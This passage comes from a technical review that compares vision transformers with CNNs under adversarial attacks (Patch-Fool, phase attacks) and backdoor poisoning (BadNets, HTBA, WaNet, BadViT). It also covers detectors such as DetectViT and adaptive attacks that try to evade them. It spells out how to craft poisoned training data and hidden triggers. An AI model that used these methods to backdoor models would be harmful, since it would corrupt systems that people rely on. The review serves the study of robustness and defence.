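The standard attacks spread a small change over the whole picture. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, designed an attack for ViTs that does the reverse. It changes one of the 196 image patches by any amount and leaves the rest of the picture alone:

1. Run the picture through the ViT. For each image patch, add up the attention it receives from all the others in the fifth layer, and choose the one with the highest total.
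2. Compute the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels in that image patch.
3. Add a small multiple of a second gradient, which increases the attention that this image patch attracts in every layer. Remove any part of it that would lower the cross-entropy loss.
4. Change the pixels accordingly, and repeat for 250 steps.

The softmax in self-attention suggests why this could work. If a vector's query matches all 197 keys equally well, each key gets about 0.5% of the attention. If the attacker can raise one image patch's score by 5 before the softmax, that patch's share rises to 43%, and an increase of 8 raises it to 94%. The altered patch can then dominate what every other patch receives, whereas in the early layers of a CNN it can affect only nearby positions.

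For CNNs, Patch-Fool picks the square where the loss has the steepest gradient. Fu and colleagues tested the published DeiT and ResNet models on 2,500 ImageNet images. Under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.001, DeiT-S was 18.70 points more accurate than ResNet-50 (53.70% against 35.00%). Under Patch-Fool with one image patch, DeiT-S was 16.31 points less accurate than ResNet-50.

The attack's attention-based steps contribute less than its design suggests. In a version with only the cross-entropy loss, DeiT-S kept 6.25% accuracy when attention guided the choice of image patch and 7.41% when the choice was random. ResNet-50 kept 24.00% with its best selection method. Most of the damage to DeiT-S therefore comes from rewriting one whole image patch, whichever one it is. The larger models' accuracies were closer in this version, at 22.12% for DeiT-B and 22.64% for ResNet-152, though the full attack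 reduced DeiT-B to 18.95%.

Patch-Fool's altered square fits exactly into the ViT's grid, which favours the attack. A square that straddled four image patches might do less harm to a ViT, while a CNN has no such grid. This alignment may partly explain why DeiT-S did so badly against Patch-Fool but beat an ordinary ResNet-50 under the texture attack, whose patches don't have to follow the grid. The texture attack also chooses from a fixed set of textures, while Patch-Fool uses the model's gradients to set every pixel in the square.

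Adversarial training narrows the gap between transformers and convolutional networks under Patch-Fool but does not close it. Fu and colleagues adversarially trained two smaller models, DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. When Patch-Fool attacked one image patch, this training raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy from 4.01% to 22.48% and ResNet-18's from 12.66% to 23.48%. With two patches attacked, the trained DeiT-Ti reached 6.25% and the trained ResNet-18 11.58%, although DeiT-Ti was the more robust of the two under ordinary PGD.

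### Density and strength

Fu and colleagues also varied how many pixels the attacker could change and how far apart those pixels could be. In this table, the attacker changes either about 25 or about 250 pixels in the whole picture, each by any amount. For comparison, one image patch has 256 pixels.

| Pixels changed | Image patches they may lie in | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 68.99% | 57.01% |
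| 25 | 4 | 65.99% | 47.96% |
| 25 | All 196 | 68.39% | 49.20% |
| 250 | 1 | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| 250 | 4 | 3.61% | 6.93% |
| 250 | 16 | 1.44% | 1.24% |
| 250 | All 196 | 3.57% | 0.16% |

When an attack changes 25 pixels, the ViT does better than the CNN wherever those pixels lie. When it changes 250, the CNN does better if the pixels fill one image patch, but the ViT does better once they can spread over 16 or more patches. With that much spread, both models score close to zero, so the lower rows of the table are little help in judging which one is safer to use.

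The strength of the change has a similar effect. When the attacker could change one image patch by at most 8 out of 255 per pixel value, DeiT-S kept 66.83% and ResNet-50 kept 51.16%. At 32 out of 255, DeiT-S still led by 45.83% to 35.18%, but at 128 it fell behind, 14.50% to 24.64%. A CNN therefore seems more sensitive to weak or scattered changes, and a ViT to strong changes concentrated in one of its input patches. However, these published models were trained differently, and CutMix alone moved a ResNet-50 by 29 points under the texture attack, so this experiment cannot show how much of the pattern would remain after matched training.

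### Attacks on phase

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, found a similar reversal by changing the picture's wave patterns instead of its pixels. A Fourier transform describes each wave pattern by its magnitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its peaks fall). Shifting the phases moves edges and shapes slightly without making any pattern stronger or weaker. Kim and colleagues attacked the pixels, the magnitudes or the phases, each time minimising

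λ·(distance from the original picture) − (cross-entropy loss),

where a larger λ keeps the change smaller. They compared the attacks at equal image quality, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two pictures are more alike.

The pixel attack worked best against the ResNets, and the phase attack worked best against the ViTs and Swin. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers did as well as the ResNets or better under the pixel attack, but worse under the other two. This pattern disappeared when the perturbations were small enough to give a PSNR above 45 to 50 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change in pixel value of about 1 out of 255. Many earlier comparisons used very small budgets, so they would not have shown it.

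The perturbations fit the frequency hypothesis from the comparisons of published models. The phase attack mainly changed high frequencies when it targeted ResNet50 and low frequencies when it targeted the transformers. Restricting it to high frequencies made it more effective against ResNet50 and much less effective against ViT-B.

The pixel attack could have produced any picture that the phase attack produces, since changing phases also changes pixels. If the phase attack fools a ViT more often at the same image quality, the pixel attack has missed some adversarial examples. Part of the ViTs' apparent advantage under pixel-based attacks may therefore arise because those attacks are worse at finding adversarial examples for ViTs. Kim and colleagues tested only published models without adversarial training. For adversarially trained CNNs and ViTs, *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial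 Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) recommends paying more attention to low and middle frequencies.

### Comparisons and mechanistic studies since 2025

More recent work has not settled on a common training recipe. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained its CNNs with early stopping and no data augmentation, but trained its ViTs for a fixed 300 epochs with random crops because the CNN settings lowered their accuracy. The robust ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) include a ResNet-101 trained on a short SGD schedule, and a ViT, a Swin and a ConvNeXt trained for 300 epochs with AdamW. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) acknowledges that early claims for ViTs often relied on unfair comparisons and that ViTs are more likely than CNNs to collapse during adversarial training.

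*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) applied several adversarial training methods, including TRADES, to CNNs and ViTs. With every method, clean and robust accuracy were markedly lower on ViT-B/16 than on the CNNs. The paper attributes this to fundamental conflicts between ViTs and current adversarial training, particularly noisy gradients that make the estimated worst-case changes inaccurate. "Fundamental" is probably too strong, because Wu and colleagues' ViT matched the best CNNs on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. The result is better evidence that methods developed on CNNs need further tuning to work well on ViTs.

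Few of these studies examine how the networks work internally. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of ViTs and CNNs mostly measure performance and do not analyse what attention does during adversarial training. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined a ViT-B/16 layer by layer, but they use "adversarial" more loosely. They fine-tuned the model on images with Gaussian blur or noise, which are not optimised to fool it.

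Fine-tuning on strong blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. It barely changed accuracy on noisy pictures, and fine-tuning on noise barely changed accuracy on blurred ones. To see where the improvement arose, Gao and colleagues applied the model's final classifier to the classification token after each layer. After fine-tuning, the correct class became the top answer in an earlier layer. They also trained sparse autoencoders on a late layer and compared the features of each picture with those of its blurred copy. The similarities were nearly the same before and after fine-tuning, so the model had apparently not learned very different features.

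This does not show whether training on worst-case changes would alter a ViT's features, because the fine-tuned models were never attacked. Gorton and Lewis found signs that adversarial training changes how ResNet18 stores its features, but they studied a CNN with a different method, so the two results don't conflict. A better test would adversarially train a ViT and a CNN on matched data and analyse both with the same tools.

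## Backdoor experiments on vision transformers

A backdoor attacker alters the training data, whereas the attackers in the comparisons so far altered images after training. A backdoor attack therefore depends on how easily a ViT learns a rule planted in its training data.

### How a model learns the rule

Training lowers the loss using any pattern that helps predict the labels, including one planted by an attacker. Suppose an attacker pastes a small square onto a picture of a cat and labels it "truck". A ten-class model gives the picture a logit of 6 for "cat" and 0 for every other class, so the probability of "truck" is about 0.2% and the loss is about 6.0. If training then produces an internal feature that adds 12 to the truck logit only when the square is present, the loss on this example drops to about 0.003. The logits for pictures without the square stay the same, so the owner sees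 no change in clean accuracy.

The square is also a more reliable clue than most natural ones. Real trucks vary in shape and colour, while the trigger looks much the same every time and nearly always comes with the attacker's label. This is why poisoning a small share of the training set can be enough to implant the backdoor.

### Squares, blends and warps

Most of the experiments on ViTs use one of three kinds of trigger:

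- A small visible square, as in *BadNets*. It replaces the pixels in one place, and an attacker can print it and stick it on an object.
- A blended pattern, which covers the whole picture faintly. If t is the pattern, the triggered picture is (1 − α)·x + α·t. With α = 0.2, a black pixel under a white part of the pattern rises from 0 to 51 out of 255.
- A slight warp, as in an attack called WaNet. It bends the picture smoothly, moving its contents a little without adding any pattern. The attacker has to process the whole picture at test time, which is hard to do to a physical object.

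A small square trigger may fall inside one of a ViT's 196 image patches, while a trigger that blends a pattern into the image or warps it changes nearly all of them.

The digits with triggers in *BadNets* had false labels. Correct-label (or "clean-label") poisoning is harder because a truck image labelled "truck" already has a low loss, so the model learns little about the trigger from it.

The Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack (HTBA) avoids this difficulty and also keeps the trigger out of the training data. Say the attacker wants mountain bikes with the trigger to come out as "iPod". For each poisoned example, the attacker starts from an iPod photograph t and a bike photograph s with the trigger pasted on, and looks for a picture z that solves

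minimise ‖h(z) − h(s)‖², subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε,

where h is the list of internal features that a pre-trained network computes. To a person, z is an iPod with the correct label. To the network, it resembles a triggered bike. A classifier trained on those features learns to call such things iPods, and at test time the attacker pastes the real trigger onto a bike. The poisoned pictures are close relatives of adversarial examples, since the attacker makes them by changing pixels within a budget to mislead a network.

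### When the attack works on everything

In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) took models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned them on data that was less than 10% poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.47% on a ViT and 97.17% on ResNet18. With WaNet, the ASR was above 99% for both.

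This shows that self-attention does not protect against ordinary backdoor attacks. The result doesn't indicate which architecture is more vulnerable, because the attack success rate is almost 100% on both. The same problem arose with adversarial budgets large enough to defeat every model. Comparing the architectures requires an attack weak enough to fail some of the time.

### 600 photographs out of 1.3 million

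Akshayvarun Subramanya and colleagues used a much weaker attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022). They made 600 correctly labelled HTBA pictures with a 30×30-pixel trigger, about 0.05% of ImageNet, and added them to the training set. They then trained only the last layer of each published model. The ASR was 61.4% for ViT-Base, 34.8% for ResNet50, 55.0% for VGG16 (an older CNN) and 83.9% for CaiT, a deeper relative of the ViT.

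The figure of 0.05% understates the strength of the attack, because each attack concerns a single pair of classes, such as bike and iPod. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training pictures, so the 600 poisoned pictures make up nearly a third of everything labelled "iPod".

The ASRs are averages over ten pairs of classes. Across these pairs, ViT-Base's ASR ranges from 32% (can openers into cockatoos) to 84% (electric locomotives into tiger beetles), and ResNet50's ranges from 6% to 60%. ViT-Base has the higher ASR in nine of the ten pairs and an equal one in the tenth, so its higher average doesn't depend on just one or two pairs.

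In *Are vision transformers more robust than CNNs for Backdoor attacks?*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2023) conclude that the answer is no. They report that the standard ViT was the least robust architecture they tested and ResMLP the most robust. ResMLP mixes information between image patches using weights that are fixed after training, whereas self-attention computes new weights for each image. This paper is an earlier version of one the team published in 2024, so the two are not independent results.

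### What the 2024 version added

*A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani et al., 2024) tests BadNets and WaNet, as well as HTBA, on every architecture. HTBA's attack success rate on CaiT is now 81.6% instead of 83.9%; the figures for the other three models above are unchanged.

| Model | Type | BadNets | HTBA | WaNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
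| VGG16 | Older CNN | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet18 | CNN | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% | 41.3% |
| ResNet50 | CNN | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| PatchConv | CNN with one attention block at the end | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| ViT-Base | ViT | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% | 57.6% |
| CaiT | Deeper ViT | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% | 59.9% |
| ResMLP | No attention or convolution | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |

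ViT-Base has a higher ASR than all three ordinary CNNs under every attack. The paper calls it the least robust model, although CaiT's average ASR is slightly higher. PatchConv's ASR is about the same as the CNNs', so having some attention doesn't always raise the ASR.

To test whether attention was responsible, the team trained two versions of ViT-Small from scratch on ImageNet, one with self-attention and one with ResMLP's fixed mixing instead. They then poisoned the last layer as before. Without self-attention, the ASR fell from 69.0% to 54.4% for BadNets, from 56.2% to 37.4% for HTBA and from 27.4% to 20.4% for WaNet. One possible reason is that fixed mixing makes it harder for the few image patches containing the trigger to dominate the output. This is the study's best evidence that attention matters, since the two networks are otherwise the same. But clean accuracy also fell, from 78.2%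 to 72.7%, and a network that extracts less from its input may also be worse at detecting triggers.

Training only the last layer limits what these experiments can show about ViTs and CNNs. The poisoned data doesn't change the frozen layers, so the ASR depends on whether the published model already has features that respond to the trigger. Those features come from pre-training, and the published models were trained differently. With HTBA, the ASR also depends on how well the attacker can match one image's features to another's, and the experiments used the settings that the attack's inventors suggested.

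In a small supplementary test, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024) trained the whole network on poisoned data. BadNets reached an ASR of 98.4% on ViT-Small and 89.2% on ResMLP, compared with 69.0% and 27.0% when only the last layer was trained. Most of ResMLP's resistance therefore disappeared once the network could learn to detect the trigger. The test included no CNN, so it is unclear how much of the gap between ViTs and CNNs would have remained with full training.

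### Faint patterns that a ViT doesn't learn

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, fine-tuned whole networks and found that the results depend on the trigger. They poisoned 10% of ImageNet with false labels and fine-tuned published ResNets and DeiTs (ViTs trained on ImageNet alone) for one epoch. The blended trigger was a Hello Kitty picture, mixed in at 2% or 4% during training and at 20% at test time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

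| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 16×16 square, filling one image patch | 91.5% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| The same square, moved 8 pixels across and down | 92.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| White 32×32 square | 93.5% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Blended, 2% in training | 94.8% | 94.7% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Blended, 4% in training | 99.2% | 99.9% | 91.5% | 94.8% |

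Yuan and colleagues stress that ViTs are more sensitive to squares that line up with their image patches. The table supports this, but the effect is only a few percentage points, and it disappears when the square straddles four image patches. By far the largest difference is that the ResNets were more vulnerable to the faintest blend, which worked on them about 95% of the time and on the DeiTs about 21% of the time.

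That gap may partly reflect how fast each network learned. All four trained for one epoch at the same small learning rate. In the faint-blend run, ResNet-18's clean accuracy dropped from 69.1% to 58.7%, while DeiT-T's dropped only from 72.0% to 71.4%, so the same settings changed the CNN much more. With longer fine-tuning, the DeiTs might have learned the pattern too.

The poisoning rate has a similarly abrupt effect. On DeiT-T, the white square had an ASR of 94.2% when 2% of the training data was poisoned, but only 0.02% when 1% was. Subramanya and colleagues reached 69.6% on ViT-Base with a rate of 0.05%, but they trained for ten epochs and concentrated their poison on one pair of classes. The poisoning rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will work.

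Yuan and colleagues then designed BadViT, an attack that optimises the contents of the square to draw as much of the ViT's attention as possible. A model trained only on clean data almost never gave the attacker's label on images with this square. After training with a poisoning rate of 0.2%, DeiT-T gave that label 95.25% of the time. An attacker who tailors the trigger to self-attention therefore needs far less poisoned data than one who uses a white square. This is a real weakness, but there was no equivalent test on CNNs, and an attacker could presumably optimise triggers for them too.

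### Weak attacks in BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (2024) is the broadest test of these attacks. It pairs 12 attacks with 16 defences on four datasets and four architectures, including ViT-B/16, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. It trains each architecture with a basic procedure and no added techniques.

Some of the attacks did poorly on the benchmark's ViTs. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) used ViTs released with the benchmark in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, a study of how ViTs represent triggers internally. They report that at a poisoning rate of 1%, some attacks had an ASR of only around 40% to 70%. They left out one attack, which used a smooth low-frequency trigger, because its ASR was below 5% on every available ViT. This is a little surprising, since the tests on adversarial examples suggested that ViTs rely more on low frequencies than CNNs do.

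These results count against any general claim that ViTs are easy to backdoor. They don't show that ViTs are safer than CNNs, which would require comparing their ASRs with those of the benchmark's CNNs under the same attacks. An ASR of 40% would still be serious, because an attacker who can try several images needs only one to succeed.

The comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| | Doan and colleagues | Subramanya and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
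|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 and others | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Poisoning rate | Under 10% | 0.05%, one pair of classes | 10% |
| What the poisoned data trained | Pre-trained model | Last layer only, in the main tests | Whole model, one epoch |
| Higher ASR | Level | ViT | ViT for aligned squares, CNN for blends |

Neither family seems consistently harder to backdoor. ViTs seem to learn compact triggers slightly more easily, particularly when the trigger aligns with the patch grid, and to learn very faint triggers spread across the whole image less easily.

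### Dropping and shuffling image patches

A ViT's input is a sequence of image patches, which a defender can rearrange before the model adds the position embeddings. Doan and colleagues found that such changes affect clean accuracy and the ASR differently, and built a detector on this:

1. Take the incoming picture and drop some of its image patches at random, or shuffle their order.
2. Classify the result, and note whether the label has changed.
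3. Repeat this many times and count the changes.
4. Compare the count with a threshold set on clean pictures.

If the trigger sits in one image patch, dropping that patch removes it, while dropping a background patch from a clean image usually doesn't change the predicted label. Dropping patches can't remove a blended pattern or a warp, because every remaining patch still carries part of it, so the defence also shuffles patches.

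Other teams report conflicting results for patch processing against BadViT. Yuan and colleagues tried the dropping version on 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures. With 100 trials per picture and 1% of the image patches dropped, it flagged 99.6% of the triggered pictures but also, by their account, nearly all the clean ones. (Their table labels the figure for clean pictures a "true negative rate", which normally means the share correctly left unflagged, but their discussion treats it as false alarms.) With 10% dropped, it flagged fewer than a fifth of either kind. Huang and colleagues, whose own detector is described later in this section, found that patch processing caught 90.6% of BadViT's triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 18.4% of the clean ones.

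Backdoor defences designed for CNNs don't reliably protect ViTs. Karayalçin and colleagues point to BackdoorBench results in which defences that work well on CNNs do significantly worse on ViTs. Yuan and colleagues tested a defence that looks for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign other images to a given class, and repeats this for every class. On a DeiT-T with the BadViT backdoor, it detected the backdoor but identified the wrong target class.

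### Blocking the most influential region

Subramanya and colleagues used a ViT's attention to find the trigger. Their defence computes a heat map of which parts of the picture most influenced the answer. For ViTs the map combines attention and gradients across the layers, and for CNNs it comes from Grad-CAM, a common method that uses the last feature maps. The defence then blacks out the strongest 30×30 region and classifies the picture again. The results against HTBA were:

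| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

With the defence, ViT-Base had a lower ASR than any of the ordinary CNNs, although its ASR was higher without it. The blacked-out region usually overlapped the trigger on ViT-Base and almost never on ResNet50. Two other kinds of heat map did no better than Grad-CAM on ResNet18. On triggered pictures, ViT-Base predicted the true label 21.4% of the time without the defence and 66.0% with it, so blacking out the region restored the right answer in most cases.

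The defence runs the model twice, which doubles the time per picture. It also removes the most informative part of clean pictures, so ViT-Base loses two points of clean accuracy and CaiT more than seven. The defender has to guess the trigger's size, although blocks from 10×10 to 70×70 pixels all lowered ViT-Base's ASR to some extent.

Training can reduce the damage. Subramanya and colleagues trained a version of ViT-Base on images with the most influential patches removed, so that it couldn't rely on one small region. Its ASR was 42.0% without the test-time block and 8.0% with it.

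Spread-out triggers are much harder to defend against because there is no single region to block. Against WaNet, the defence lowered ViT-Base's ASR only from 41.8% to 36.0%, while blocking a random region lowered it to 39.6%. Against a blended pattern, the defence lowered the ASR from 86.0% to 65.2%. All these attacks predate the defence. An adaptive attacker could, for example, use two squares far apart or place an eye-catching decoy elsewhere in the picture.

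### Comparing the attention heads

Later attackers designed backdoors specifically to avoid attention-based detection. Detection methods have also changed. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the attention heads with one another instead of looking for a single area of high attention. On a clean image, the heads in a layer attend to different places, and their attention is concentrated to a similar degree. A square trigger tends to draw nearly all of them to the same place. A faint blended trigger narrows the attention of some heads to a few image patches, while other heads spread theirs over many.

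DetectViT computes a score for each case, using how the classification token divides its attention among the image patches:

- Overlap. It measures the cosine similarity between the attention maps of every pair of heads in a layer, and averages over the pairs.
- Uneven concentration. It computes the entropy of each head's map, which is 0 if all the attention goes to one image patch and about 5.3 if it is spread evenly over 196. It then takes the variance across the heads.

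For each score, the method keeps its highest value across all layers. It flags the picture if either score is more than three standard deviations above the average for a small set of clean pictures, by default 128 photographs of plants and animals. It needs no training data and doesn't use the model's answer.

Huang and colleagues tested it on four attacks. BadViT, TrojViT and BadCLIP use optimised local triggers. BadVision uses a blended trigger against the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words.

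| Attack | Caught by DetectViT | False alarms | Caught by patch processing | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% | 1.6% | 90.6% | 18.4% |
| TrojViT | 90.8% | 5.9% | 87.6% | 21.4% |
| BadCLIP | 100% | 0.2% | 87.0% | 26.8% |
| BadVision | 96.0% | 3.0% | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The detector needs both scores, because overlap alone caught none of the BadVision pictures and uneven concentration alone caught only 44.2% of the TrojViT pictures. The detector takes 12 to 23 milliseconds per picture, compared with more than half a second for patch processing. The model would spend most of those milliseconds classifying the picture anyway.

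False alarms are still a problem in realistic use. Huang and colleagues put triggers on 5% of their test pictures, but a deployed system would probably receive a far smaller share. If 100 pictures out of 100,000 carried a trigger, a detector with the rates found for BadVision would catch 96 of them and wrongly flag about 3,000 clean pictures. The false-alarm rate also depends on which clean pictures are used to set the threshold, and it rose to 20.3% for TrojViT when these were 64 photographs of food.

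Unlike the blocking defence, DetectViT has been tested against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker trains the backdoor to keep both scores low. BadViT kept its 100% ASR, but the model's clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 40.7% and DetectViT still detected every triggered image. BadCLIP escaped detection almost completely, but its ASR dropped to 14.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that an attacker can't suppress the signals without destroying the attack.

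The BadVision results don't support the claim that evading the detector destroys the attack. When the attacker suppressed only the concentration score, the ASR fell from 99% to 35%, but the detector caught none of the triggered images. The TrojViT test is uninformative because that attack plants its backdoor in the final classifier and leaves the attention layers unchanged, so the penalty had nothing to act on. A proper adaptive attack would change the trigger instead.

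DetectViT also needs a classification token, which some transformers, including Swin, don't have. It did well against a low-frequency trigger and correct-label poisoning, but it wasn't tested on WaNet, the warping attack that the blocking defence barely affected.

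## Why robustness to altered inputs does not stop backdoors

A model can resist every small change to a clean image and still contain a backdoor. Robust accuracy measures how often a model's answers stay correct when clean images are changed by at most a distance ε, and most triggers change an image by much more than that.

Suppose an attacker turns a 3×3 square white in the black corner of a CIFAR-10 picture. This changes only 27 of the picture's 3,072 colour values, but each changes by 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031). The change has an ℓ2 length of √27, or about 5.2, which is more than ten times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

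Now take a classifier f that is perfectly robust at 8/255, and build a second classifier g from it:

- If all nine corner pixels are brighter than 0.9, g answers "truck".
- Otherwise, g gives the same answer as f.

Someone attacking a clean picture with a dark corner can brighten the corner pixels by only 0.031, far too little to reach 0.9. On such pictures g is exactly as accurate and robust as f, yet the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) is 100%. A few clean pictures have white corners and would trigger the rule by accident, but a rarer pattern, such as a checkerboard, would prevent most of these accidents.

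The wrong output for the triggered picture is also stable. An attack within the budget can darken the white pixels only to 0.969, so g still outputs "truck". A certificate for that picture would therefore certify the attacker's label.

Robustness does limit a backdoor if the trigger changes no value by more than ε, because the trigger is then one of the changes that robust accuracy covers. If a model has 90% robust accuracy on pictures outside the target class, the ASR on those pictures can be at most 10%, however the model was trained. This limit applies only to true robust accuracy, not to an estimate made with PGD, which might miss the one small pattern that the attacker planted.

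### Training with the attacker's labels

Ordinary training teaches a model to use any feature that helps predict the label, including a planted trigger. Adversarial training doesn't correct this, because it also treats every label as correct. For example, a poisoned training image might show a cat with a square added as the trigger and carry the label "truck". Adversarial training finds the small change to the image that makes "truck" least likely, then adjusts the weights so that the model still answers "truck". The change leaves the square almost intact, so the training can make the model respond to the square more reliably.

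Adversarial training may have an even larger effect when the poisoned pictures have correct labels. A picture of a truck with the square also contains many other cues for "truck", some of them fragile. The training attack disrupts the fragile cues at every step but leaves the square, which becomes one of the more dependable cues.

A ViT's low sensitivity to high frequencies gives no protection either. The model learned it from clean photographs, and training on poisoned data can change it. The first layer of ViT-B/16 can represent even the finest pattern. Suppose one colour alternates between 0 and 1 from pixel to pixel in a 16×16 image patch, and the layer's weights for that colour are 0.01 at the bright pixels and −0.01 at the dark ones. The 128 bright pixels then produce a response of 1.28, while a uniform patch of any brightness produces 0. Training will tend to find weights like these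 if they lower the loss on the poisoned pictures, though it may need more such pictures.

### Higher attack success after adversarial training

Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), tested adversarial training on data with correct-label poisoning. They put a sticker in the bottom right corner of some training pictures from the target class. It measured 3×3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21×21 on ImageNet. They trained CNNs with and without PGD, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two.

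| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training raised the attack success rate (ASR) on all three datasets. The ASR also rose when training used ℓ2 budgets, when the networks were wider, and when the sticker appeared in a random corner. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of a one-pixel trigger rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. Interval bound propagation, a form of certified training, produced an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.8% for ordinary training on the same poisoned data.

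Weng and colleagues explain that robust networks rely more on features that survive small changes, such as a sticker. This is plausible, but their direct evidence is a comparison of heat maps for a few pictures, and another of their results doesn't fit the explanation well. Without adversarial training, adding layers that remove noise from a network's internal features raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.6%, although accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%. The ASR can therefore rise for reasons other than robustness.

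They also tried a subtler trigger, which sets the blue values in the corner to zero. They describe it as a non-robust, high-frequency pattern, yet adversarial training raised its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The trigger is subtle to the eye but numerically large. For example, lowering a blue value from 120 to 0 is 15 times the change that the budget allows.

The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) recommends a narrower claim than a general trade-off, namely that robust models rely on different features and so tend to pick up triggers that agree with the picture's class. The results support this claim better. With false labels, ordinary training on the same kind of sticker already gave an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet, so adversarial training could hardly have raised it.

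### The kind of change used in training

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on both the trigger and the attack used in training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 checkerboard trigger on 0.5% of the pictures, all correctly labelled. Under ℓ∞ adversarial training, the attack success rate rose with the perturbation budget and was still 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255 the attack success rate dropped almost to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

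A budget of 16/255 is only about a sixteenth of the difference between black and white, so the drop can't have happened because the budget now covers the trigger. The drop may not be general either. Gao and colleagues criticise Weng and colleagues' earlier study for ignoring the size of the budget, but Weng and colleagues also trained at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and their ASR was 100%.

The earlier study gives a poisoning rate of 5% and the later one 0.5%, but these may be the same amount of poison on CIFAR-10. The 5% can't be a share of the whole training set on ImageNet, where one class makes up only about 0.1% of the pictures. If it means 5% of the target class on CIFAR-10 too, the poisoning rate doesn't explain the studies' different results, which would then have to come from something else, such as the network, the trigger or the training schedule.

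Spatial adversarial training worked much better against the checkerboard. It moves pixels slightly during training instead of changing their values, which distorts the pattern. The ASR fell to 3.03%, with 84.21% clean accuracy. Training with random movements reduced clean accuracy by about as much but left the ASR at 44.98%, so searching for the most harmful movement helps.

The order reversed for a Hello Kitty picture blended faintly into the whole image. ℓ∞ training at 4/255 reduced the ASR from 98.47% to 4.56%, while spatial training left it at around 80%. Blended triggers often change some pixels by far more than 4/255, so this training may work even when a trigger lies partly outside the budget. Perhaps the training attack can imitate or obscure a faint pattern spread over many pixels more easily than a solid square. All the kinds of adversarial training tested removed WaNet easily.

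A defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial changes with ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. On CIFAR-10, this brought the ASR below 6% for all seven triggers tested but lowered average clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, average clean accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%, and one blended trigger still had an ASR of 22.88%.

They also tried an adaptive attack, but only against ℓ∞ training at 8/255. It optimised the poisoned images against an adversarially trained substitute model, and its ASR stayed below 3%. The attack was not very strong even against ordinary training, where its ASR ranged from 1.66% to 48.68% depending on how much it could change the poisoned images. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence that the defence is secure.

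### A trigger inside the budget

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found the opposite of the trade-off. They put a faint "X" in the top left corner of MNIST digits and gave them a false label. The "X" changed each pixel by at most 0.3, which was also the ℓ∞ budget for adversarial training. With 5% to 30% of the training set poisoned, ordinary training gave an attack success rate of 100%. Adversarial training reduced it to at most 5% when the target was the digit 0, and to at most 6% across all ten targets.

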